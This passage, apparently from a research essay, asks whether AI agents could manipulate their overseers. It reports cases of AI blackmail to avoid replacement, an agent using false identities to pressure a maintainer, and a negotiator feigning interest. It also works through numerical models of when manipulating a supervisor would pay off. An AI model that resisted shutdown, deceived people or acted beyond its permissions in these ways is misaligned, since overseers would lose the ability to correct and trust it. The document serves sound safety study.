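But a supervisor who realises what a message is for may stop trusting the agent altogether. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of exposing the agent, and either result ends the matter, the chance of ever succeeding is at most

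0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

The agent can raise its chance above that by making better attempts, but not by making more of them. An agent that knew the supervisor well enough to succeed 30% of the time and be caught 10% of the time would have a 75% chance of eventually succeeding. These numbers are invented, but they show why knowing one individual could matter far more here than personalisation did in the mass-persuasion experiments, where it added less than a point.

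Overseers may also be on their guard, since watching for bad behaviour can be part of their job. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, point out that a specious argument can make an overseer more attentive and less trusting. A clumsy attempt at manipulation could therefore leave the agent worse off than if it had said nothing.

Flattery succeeds once the listener is pleased, but getting a request approved takes more than the overseer's good opinion. A supervisor can like an agent and agree with its request, yet still refuse because company rules forbid it or a colleague must also approve it.

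### The premises

A system might plead against shutdown in words copied from fiction, with no plan behind them. The more serious worry is that a system would set out to manipulate its overseer and have a good chance of success. That requires five things to be true:

- The system has an aim that the overseer could block.
- It knows its own situation, including who can stop it.
- It can predict how this person will react.
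- It can carry a plan through.
- Influencing the overseer looks better to it than the alternatives.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed conditions for AI systems that seek power by any route, and they cover most of this list. Three of them concern planning. Agentic planning is the ability to search over plans, choose one by some criteria and carry it out. Planning-driven behaviour means that this process produced the behaviour in question. Execution coherence means that the system sticks to its plan long enough to complete it.

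### An aim that the overseer could block

The agent's aim can be harmless. An agent told to finish a project can't do so if someone shuts it down halfway, and extra resources help with almost any task. Systems with very different goals would therefore find the same means useful, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

The system's aim also has to reach far enough into the future. In Carlsmith's example, a system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to acquire extra computing power and use it. A campaign lasting weeks only makes sense for a system whose aim will still matter afterwards. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems with unlimited time horizons, but thinks tasks such as helping a company grow over five years would require fairly long ones.

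Instructions can supply such an aim. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports tests of four older models with and without pressure, and with and without an explicit long-term goal. Adding the goal had the largest effect, raising the rate of scheming (covert pursuit of the goal) to between 74% and 81%. But the experimenters wrote the goal, so the result doesn't show that these models would have formed one themselves.

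Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The gap between what would be useful to people and what they pursue grows with the amount of power at stake. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

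Thorstad's objection works well against the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity. It has less force against the claim that an agent might manipulate someone to get one more permission, since many people who would never commit a serious crime have flattered a manager to get something they wanted.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give people tumours for research. But a model that answers correctly in a chat may act differently when working as an agent. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) concluded that safety training based on ordinary conversations had been enough for Anthropic's chat models but not for models using software tools.

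### Knowing the situation and the person

An agent can often learn who controls it from its instructions or from the emails it handles. To manipulate that person, it must also think of manipulation as an option, which Carlsmith treats as a separate condition. Most employees never consider embezzling from their company, which is harmless because they would reject the idea if it occurred to them. Relying on a system that would choose manipulation if it thought of it would be much riskier, because safety would then depend on the idea never occurring to it.

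A model can have information about oversight without using it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes between knowing in general how people evaluate language models and behaving differently because one is being evaluated. A model trained on thousands of papers about AI testing may have only the general knowledge. If it does understand its own situation, it may also realise that people can read its messages, which is a reason to behave well while they are looking.

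The premise about predicting the individual has the least direct evidence. An agent that had handled a supervisor's correspondence for months would have much more information than the models in the persuasion experiments did, if it could still use what it had read. But the supervisor's answer might depend on a conversation with a colleague that the agent never saw. Levy and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, asked eight experts how much a misaligned AI would raise the chance of a bad decision compared with a well-behaved one. The experts' average estimates were about 20 to 30 percentage points, though they disagreed widely.

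### Carrying the plan through

A language model asked for a business plan may write a decent one. But as Carlsmith notes, it hasn't chosen its words by predicting their consequences and comparing them with those of other words. The danger depends on whether the system uses planning to choose what it says to its overseer, so the ability to plan is weaker evidence of danger than it might seem.

An agent can also fail to carry out its plan, as people do when they resolve to go to the gym every day. Suppose a campaign needs 20 messages and the agent has a 95% chance of keeping to its plan at each one. It would get through all 20 without a lapse only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per message, it would do so 82% of the time. An agent can recover from some lapses, but one careless message to a wary supervisor may expose it.

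Carlsmith thinks that existing agents meet all three planning conditions, at least in weak forms. Weak forms may be enough for a coding task, where the agent can run the program, see what broke and try again, but they may not be enough for manipulating a person, who gives much less feedback and can't be reset after a mistake.

### When influence looks better than the alternatives

Even a capable system with a suitable aim might have no good reason to manipulate anyone. Carlsmith compares the system's best option for gaining power improperly with its best acceptable option. The choice depends on how satisfied the system is with the acceptable option, how much it wants what the power would bring, how reluctant it is to do what gaining that power requires, and how badly it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

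His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she likes her current life and how much she fears being caught.

The same comparison works for an agent and its supervisor. Suppose the agent values its task at 100 with a certain permission and at 60 without it. Failed manipulation leads to shutdown, which the agent values at 0. If the agent is reluctant to manipulate people, the value of trying falls by 20.

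| The agent's position | Value of its best honest option | Chance of success that manipulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| No reluctance, and no chance to ask openly | 60 | More than 60% |
| Reluctant, and no chance to ask openly | 60 | More than 80% |
| Reluctant, but an open request succeeds half the time and a refusal costs nothing | 80 | More than 100%, so never worthwhile |
| Reluctant, but otherwise certain to be shut down | 0 | More than 20% |

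The table shows how much the agent's choice depends on its alternatives. With the same reluctance, it would never manipulate the supervisor in one position, but in another it would do so despite a four-in-five chance of exposure. Real systems may not weigh options this neatly, and Carlsmith doesn't assume they do.

Carlsmith considers the incentive condition the least certain part of the argument, even for superintelligent systems. The traditional case for it assumes a system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system needn't worry about failing, and can probably find a way to take over without doing anything it is reluctant to do. An agent that still needs a supervisor's permission is in a much weaker position, so both fear of failure and reluctance could hold it back.

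### A single threat

In 2025, Anthropic tested models in a position much like the one in the last row of the table. The researchers gave each model access to a fictional company's email. The model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the person responsible was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, of the 16 models tested, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

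Blackmail is coercion, and it requires a much simpler model of the listener than winning their trust, since most people would fear having an affair exposed.

Blackmail doesn't need a long plan either. A system that forecast only the recipient's next reaction could choose the threat if it valued staying in service and predicted that the recipient would cancel the replacement at once. It would have to connect two facts from different emails, but it wouldn't have to use one message to prepare for a later one. A system that looked further ahead might even be less likely to choose blackmail, because the recipient could give in today and report the threat tomorrow, giving the company a much better reason to replace the system. The experiment shows that a model can act against an overseer to avoid shutdown without planning more than one step ahead.

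The researchers thought the behaviour was deliberate, and wrote that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". One piece of evidence is a companion test in which a model could leave an executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert. The researchers excluded any model that did so more than 1% of the time when it had no reason to want the executive dead. When they did have a reason, most of the remaining models cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs, according to the results Willison reproduces in *Agentic Misalignment*. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intent, because it removes the motive and checks whether the behaviour disappears.

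A model that treats the scenario as a story can show the same pattern, though, because villains in stories usually have motives. Kutasov and colleagues now think that Claude largely treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be expected to. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

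The set-up also encouraged this reading. The researchers acknowledged that putting so many important facts side by side may have prompted the models to use them all. Willison reports that in an earlier version of the test, they also told Claude Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, so any long-term planning in that version may have come from the instructions.

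Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning stated that the situation was real. This makes it less likely that the model was just playing along with a test. It could still have been imitating characters in stories, since they usually believe their situation is real.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and describing models in terms of human motives. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, until the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. The criticism about anecdotes doesn't apply well to the blackmail study, because the researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model. The lack of attention to more mundane explanations is a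 better criticism, and Kutasov and colleagues' experiments partly tested one such explanation.

High rates in a purpose-built scenario are also weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers had closed off every ethical way for the models to achieve their goals, and reported that the models preferred ethical ways when they were available. At the time, they knew of no real-world case. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which they deliberately searched for failures. A low rate for one model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario in which it would have failed.

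### The maintainer who refused

A year later, agents did try to manipulate real people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

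In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used false identities to pressure one of them. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered continuing under another identity.

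This case looks much more like planning than the blackmail does. The agent gathered information before it approached anyone, dealt with several people and adjusted when they became suspicious. It succeeded only if the code was accepted, whatever the maintainer thought of it. By those criteria, the case belongs at the highest of the four levels of planning. Even if the agent copied some of its strategy from human writing, it would still have had to adapt that strategy to this project and these people.

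Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI also cautioned that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they weren't independent. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, and said it couldn't estimate how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions.

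Outside experts disagreed about how to interpret the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thought that talk of AI "going rogue" could obscure the decisions of the people who made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when these looked useful. As with chatbots trained for engagement, the agent worked out its own tactics for a goal that people had given it.

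Some evidence suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to one model or one test. Levy and colleagues report that AISI later built a simulated version and found a similar tendency to deceive in GPT-6 Astra. Lynch and colleagues mention another real incident, in which an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib to make him reverse his rejection of its code.

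Both maintainers were gatekeepers who could reject code, but unlike overseers, they had no authority to correct the agents or shut them down. An overseer would be harder to manipulate in one respect, because they can inspect an agent's work and switch it off if an attempt fails. But an overseer might be easier to manipulate if they have worked with the agent for a long time. The maintainer in AISI's test was judging code from strangers, while a supervisor who has relied on an agent's reports for months has reasons to trust it, and the agent has had months of the supervisor's replies to learn from.

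## Why long-range aims require a model of the listener

An agent with months of a supervisor's replies can learn how that supervisor reacts, but it might be able to get what it wants without learning this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions. An outsider can recover that knowledge from the agent's choices alone, however developers built or trained the agent. The theorem concerns idealised environments, so applying it to people takes some care.

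### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, such as a robot's possible positions in a building, and the agent has at least two possible actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

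A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of simple ones, and a goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also include alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

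The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves it with probability at least 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

If it does, and n is greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate of each probability P with an error of at most

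√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.2, the largest possible error is

- √(0.5 / (4 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.40 at depth 5
- √(0.5 / (100 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.08 at depth 101.

At depth 5, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90, which is almost useless. At depth 101, it must be between 0.42 and 0.58.

Even an agent that usually fails must know a lot if its failure rate holds at great enough depth. With δ = 0.9, it needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the maximum error still falls to 0.08 at depth 801. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If an event happens 1% of the time, the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.2 can be nearly 0.016, which is more than the probability itself. So a competent agent might not know how often a supervisor reports suspicious messages if the supervisor reports only one in a hundred.

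### How either-or choices reveal what an agent knows

The proof can be illustrated with a supervisor who approves any routine request with probability 0.3, however often the agent asks. An observer who wants to find this number from the agent's choices gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent will make ten requests, and its first action commits it to getting either at most k approvals or more than k.

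The agent should choose whichever is more likely. When k is 2, it should choose "more than two", which has a probability of 0.62. When k is 3, it should choose "at most three", which has a probability of 0.65. The observer tries each value of k from 0 to 10 and notes where the choice switches. A perfect agent switches at 3, and 3/10 is the correct probability.

A less competent agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but it can't be far off, because choosing a much less likely alternative would break the limit on its failure rate. With δ = 0.4, it could switch at 2 or 3, so the observer would estimate 0.2 or 0.3. More requests make the estimate more precise. Each request adds two sub-goals (making the request and getting a particular answer), and the opening choice adds one more, so depth 5 allows two requests and depth 101 allows fifty.

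The observer needs only the agent's opening choices and never has to see the supervisor answer, so the information must come from the agent.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked when the agents did well on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the questions went from depth 10 to depth 600. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the error barely fell, from 0.171 to 0.155, because they had learned little about the environment. All these agents had an explicit world model, although the method didn't use it. The experiment therefore tests the recovery method, but not whether an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

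### When only the next reaction counts

A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its choices put no limits on any of the probabilities. Whatever it chooses, the observer can't rule out that all its actions have the same effects, in which case every choice would be optimal and the probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1.

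When the task is to influence a listener, this agent corresponds to a system that forecasts only the listener's next reaction, one level above a system with no forecast. Its choices reveal how its options rank by likelihood of success, but not the probabilities. If it praises a weak draft to please the writer, praise must be at least as likely to please as criticism. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.8 for praise and 0.6 for criticism, or 0.08 and 0.06.

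A planner can't ignore that difference, because probabilities multiply across steps. Suppose that a direct request succeeds with probability 0.2, while an indirect approach succeeds only if two messages both please the supervisor. If each message has a 0.8 chance of doing so, the indirect approach succeeds with probability 0.64 and is better, but if each has a 0.08 chance, it succeeds with probability 0.0064 and is much worse.

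The second theorem shows that a system with only immediate goals doesn't need a listener model, but it could still have one. The fundraising chatbot that looked one reply ahead, for example, had perfectly accurate forecasts.

### A supervisor as the environment

Applying the first theorem to a supervisor means treating the agent's messages as actions and the supervisor's moods, beliefs and circumstances as states. The probabilities then describe how each message changes the supervisor, so the world model is a model of the listener. An agent that could use the supervisor to achieve many different aims, each taking several steps, would have to contain such a model.

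The theorem also limits what an ignorant agent can do. Suppose an agent has learned so little about the supervisor that nobody could use its choices to estimate the probability of a 50% reaction to within 0.2. By the bound, its failure rate would exceed 0.2 for at least one goal of depth 17 or less. If the theorem applied to people, keeping an agent from learning about its overseer would limit how well it could manipulate them over many steps.

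People don't fit the theorem's assumptions, though. The proof assumes the agent returns to the same state many times and faces the same probability each time, but a supervisor who has refused nine requests remembers them when the tenth arrives. Including the supervisor's memories in the definition of a state doesn't solve this, because the supervisor would then never be in the same state twice. The agent also can't always get from one state to another, since it can't undo its own shutdown and may never regain lost trust.

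Researchers who build world models face the same difficulty. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that existing models can't support strategic planning among several agents, partly because the other agents adapt and have their own goals. An article in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes pairing a model of the environment with an explicit model of the other agents, because simple prediction treats their behaviour as noise.

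An agent probably needs more knowledge when its listener changes, even though the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent has it. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changed environments as well as new goals. Such agents must learn what causes what, which requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

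### One rehearsed trick

The theorem applies to agents competent at many goals. An agent with one reliable trick, such as a plea that usually delays a shutdown, may know nothing else about its listener. The proof requires competence at about n carefully chosen goals, though not at every possible one, and a single either-or choice reveals only which alternative looks better to the agent.

Depth also measures the number of sub-goals, not the time they take, so "The supervisor eventually grants permission" has a depth of 1 even if it takes three months. Neither theorem covers an agent that is good only at that goal, because the first requires greater depth and the second requires goals that must be met at the next step. In principle, such an agent could have learned a fixed sequence of messages that happens to work.

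An agent can't safely practise on its own supervisor, so it would need either a sequence that works on most people or a way to predict that supervisor. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that an animal would have to solve its problems without practice if a failed attempt could be fatal, and that doing so across the paper's set of either-or tasks would require a world model.

Agents with moderately broad skills fall in between. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent competent at multi-step tasks using a limited set of actions must have a partial world model, which covers the effects of those actions. An agent that is good at getting approvals in several ways would then need to know how its supervisor reacts to requests and reports, but not how the supervisor would react to a threat.

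### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never chooses at random. But a supervisor's trust is hidden, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Allowing randomness makes the bound looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error after fifty tries rises from 0.08 to about 0.13. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or choice would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet we could learn nothing from its choices.

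The result also holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. As Cifuentes points out, this is less impressive than it sounds. The goals still refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after its opening choice, the agent in the proof can act at random until it reaches the right state. A supervisor who received random messages would probably stop the agent before it succeeded.

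The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. For example, an agent that aims only for friendly replies may not need to know whether the supervisor really trusts it. The extension therefore fixes the mathematics more than it helps with supervisors.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. The observer can ask it to choose between, say, getting three approvals in a row and getting five refusals in a row. With these questions, the estimate's error also shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

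Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles observations differently, by having the agent bet on what it will observe after certain actions. The agent may randomize its choices and only has to do well on average. A simple bet on whether the supervisor will approve isn't informative enough, because the agent would bet the same way whether the probability of approval was 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi instead has the agent choose between that bet and a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds. With ten lotteries and perfect choices, the root-mean-square error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 1% on average, the limit rises to 0.15.

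This version suits people better, because each bet concerns what happens after one particular history, and the supervisor never has to return to an earlier state. It also shows that, to bet well, an agent must remember the parts of a history that affect what the supervisor will do next. Suppose two supervisors have just sent the same message, but one will approve the next request with probability 0.8 and the other, who caught the agent in an error last week, with probability 0.2. An agent that can't tell their histories apart will win half its bets on average, while one that can will win 80%.

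But the tasks in Nayebi's theorem are predictions. An agent that bets well on a supervisor's replies must, unsurprisingly, be able to predict them, and the theorem doesn't show that getting permission requires the same skill. Nayebi notes that no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

### Containing a model and searching with it

An agent can contain a model without using it to plan. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. An agent that acts from trained habit and one that searches through possible messages could make the same choices, and the either-or method would then recover the same probabilities from both.

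*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes one way to search with an explicit model. The agent simulates several steps, takes only the first, and then plans again with the new information.

Limits on storage give us reason to suspect that very general agents do more than recall stored answers. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that did well on all of them would have to work out many answers when asked. A neural network could do this without anything an outsider would recognise as a search. However, the proofs require competence at far fewer goals.

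Searching well is also a separate skill from knowing a lot. If an agent can send any of 100 messages at each of five steps, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences. If it can rule out all but ten messages at each step, there are only 100,000. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated robot that had to move three blocks close together. They compared two search methods, both of which used a language model to predict the result of each move. A search over every possible move never found a successful sequence within its limit of four simulated attempts. When the language model first narrowed the choice to moves it judged possible, the search needed 2.75 attempts on average, though they ran each method only four times. An agent might likewise know a great deal about its supervisor and still fail to find a series of messages that works.

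## Experiments that separate planning from persuasive skill

One way to find out what planning adds to persuasion is to add planning to a system that lacks it and see how much better it does. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) did this with a program that negotiated with people by text. Later researchers built a listener that only a good planner could reliably persuade, then ran the experiment with people in its place.

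### A negotiator that simulated its partner

In the 2017 task, two people had to split five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each person, but each had their own private values, so a hat could be worth 5 points to one person and nothing to the other. If they failed to agree, both got zero. Lewis and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 of these negotiations and trained a small neural network to predict what both sides would write. The network wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily.

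They then tried two ways of making the network pursue points. In one, called rollouts, the network wrote ten possible messages at each turn. For each message, it simulated the rest of the negotiation five times, writing both sides' lines, and averaged the points it would receive. It then sent the message with the best average. The network was thus planning to the end of the conversation, using its own imitation of a human partner as the listener model.

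The other method was reinforcement learning, with the network's points as the reward. The network trained in 4,086 simulated negotiations with a copy of the imitator. The copy did not learn, because when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

The researchers tested each version on people who believed they were negotiating with another person.

| Version | Its average score | Human partner's average score | Share of negotiations ending in a deal | Its average score per deal |
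|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reward training and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Rollouts alone gave the best average score. The version that combined both methods bargained hardest and was the only one to outscore its human partners, but it averaged slightly less than the imitator because so many people walked away without a deal. It earned 8.0 points per deal, so it would have needed a deal in about 59% of negotiations to match the imitator's average of 4.7 points per negotiation.

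### Feigned interest and lost deals

Lewis and colleagues found many cases where the network feigned interest in a worthless item so it could later concede it. In one negotiation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the network, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it replied that it needed the hats and that the human could have the rest. The human accepted, and the network got all 10 of its points.

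Nobody had designed the network to deceive, but its request for the books made the later offer look generous, which is a small example of multi-step manipulation. Imitation alone made such moves unlikely, because people in the training data had generally been honest. With rollouts, the network could still choose a deceptive message that it rarely wrote, if the message appeared among the ten candidates and the simulated negotiations went well.

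The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the scores, though, because the paper describes examples but doesn't count them or compare how often each version feigned interest. Asking for nearly everything is also a common way to start haggling, so the opening demand may have involved less pretence than it seems.

The lost deals show how planning can fail when a system has a poor model of its listener. With the imitator as its partner, the combined version reached a deal 94.4% of the time and outscored it by 8.3 points to 4.2. It often rephrased the same demand at every turn, which worked better on the imitator than on people. Many people preferred getting nothing to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and the imitator didn't reproduce this behavior.

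The network also tended to start a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated the people negotiating with it. In the human negotiations, such words usually came at the end, and the other side rarely kept bargaining after them. The researchers suspected that the network had therefore learned to predict that people would accept whatever followed.

A planner looks for messages that its listener model predicts will work, so it tends to find messages whose effect the model overestimates. An agent that rehearsed against a simulation more trusting than its real supervisor could have the same problem, and might choose messages that expose its manipulation.

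### A listener that cannot be charmed

Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket passes. But the child could pass by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about Sally's beliefs.

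Planning theory of mind is harder to fake. It means using a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to test it. A persuader tries to get a listener, called the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

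The researchers chose the effects so that the target picks the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and not the others. It starts out preferring a different proposal, and if it knew everything it would prefer a third. The following table shows one of their examples. The target values safety, speed and trust equally, so a proposal gains a point for each of these the target knows it raises and loses a point for each the target knows it lowers.

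| Proposal | What the target knows | What only the persuader knows | Score at the start | Score after the two right facts | Score after all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the persuader's choice) | No effect on safety or trust | Raises speed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on safety | Raises speed and trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Raises trust, no effect on speed | Lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

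The persuader should reveal that A raises speed and that C lowers safety, but say nothing about B. Winning therefore requires misleading the target by omission. A persuader who picked six facts at random, possibly with repeats, would win about 7.5% of the time, and picking more or fewer would lower the odds.

In the first experiments, the target was a "rational bot". It believed every fact it was told and always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values, so charm, urgency and flattery had no effect on it. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. A language model, GPT-4o, classified each incoming message as giving information, asking for it or neither, and the bot sent a scripted reply.

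In the revealed condition, persuaders could see what the bot knew and valued, so a single well-chosen message could win. In the hidden condition, they had to ask the bot for this information first.

### Models that didn't ask

Moore and colleagues compared several language models with 124 people. In the revealed condition, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, which did not clearly beat chance.

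The transcripts suggest why. People asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview gave away 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. This hurt its chances because a bot that had heard too much settled on the proposal that was best for it, and nothing could then change its choice. People also benefited from having more messages. None had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

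o1-preview did much better after small changes to the game. When the researchers showed it an example of a successful game, it won 60% of the time. When they replaced free conversation with an explicit choice at each turn between asking and telling, it won 80%. These figures come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use a listener's answers well and that its main weakness was not asking for them. Models without reasoning training also asked more questions in these versions, in some cases in every game, but won no more often. Finding out what a listener thinks and deciding how to respond therefore seem to be separate skills.

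That makes the failure less reassuring as a safety limit. If a model can manipulate someone once its instructions separate asking from telling, an operator could remove the limit with a few lines of text.

Some people won every game and others never won. People did no better when they were shown the bot's mental state than when they had to ask about it. Players had to track up to 17 pieces of information, so the game may test memory and patience as well as an understanding of minds.

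### People in place of the bot

The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested o3, a more advanced OpenAI model, in three experiments. The first reused the bot and the earlier results for human persuaders.

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. Each received a set of values to act on, such as liking safety and disliking speed, and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey beforehand. A persuader could then win by changing either what the target cared about or what the target knew. Nobody knew during the game whether their partner was a person or a machine.

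| Target | Condition | Human persuaders' success | o3's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

In the hidden condition, o3 couldn't see what its targets knew or valued. It did no better than chance against the bot, but it won about half the time against people.

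With human targets, o3 had the higher success rate in every comparison, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. The samples were also small, partly because the researchers excluded any game in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't match the assigned or estimated values. In the third experiment, this removed about three quarters of o3's completed games, and its 94% success rate is 17 wins out of 18. When the researchers included the excluded games, o3's lead in the third experiment's hidden condition was also significant. o3 was therefore at least as persuasive as the human persuaders, who were ordinary online workers, and probably more so.

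Unlike o1-preview, o3 asked the bot questions in the hidden condition, averaging 4.7 per game, while people asked 6.1. But it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, often before it knew which ones would help. In one game, it spent three messages praising its proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. In the fourth message, it asked how the bot felt about these effects and learned that the bot disliked both. It then said that another effect of the proposal was more than three times as large, which made no difference because the bot counted all effects equally.

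With the role-playing people, o3 asked almost nothing in the hidden condition, only 0.4 questions per game, and still persuaded half of them.

### Why people changed their minds

To see whether the right facts had persuaded these people, Moore and colleagues used the transcripts to work out what the bot would have chosen given the same information. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of those games. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. In the third experiment, with both conditions combined, o3 persuaded 66% of people and would have persuaded the bot 12% of the time. So most of the successes must have come from something other than disclosing the right facts and withholding the rest.

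People are more cooperative than the bot, and some volunteered what they wanted. This probably helped o3, which was good at using such information when it had it. But it can't be the main explanation, because if o3 had used that information to make the right disclosures, the bot would usually have changed its choice too.

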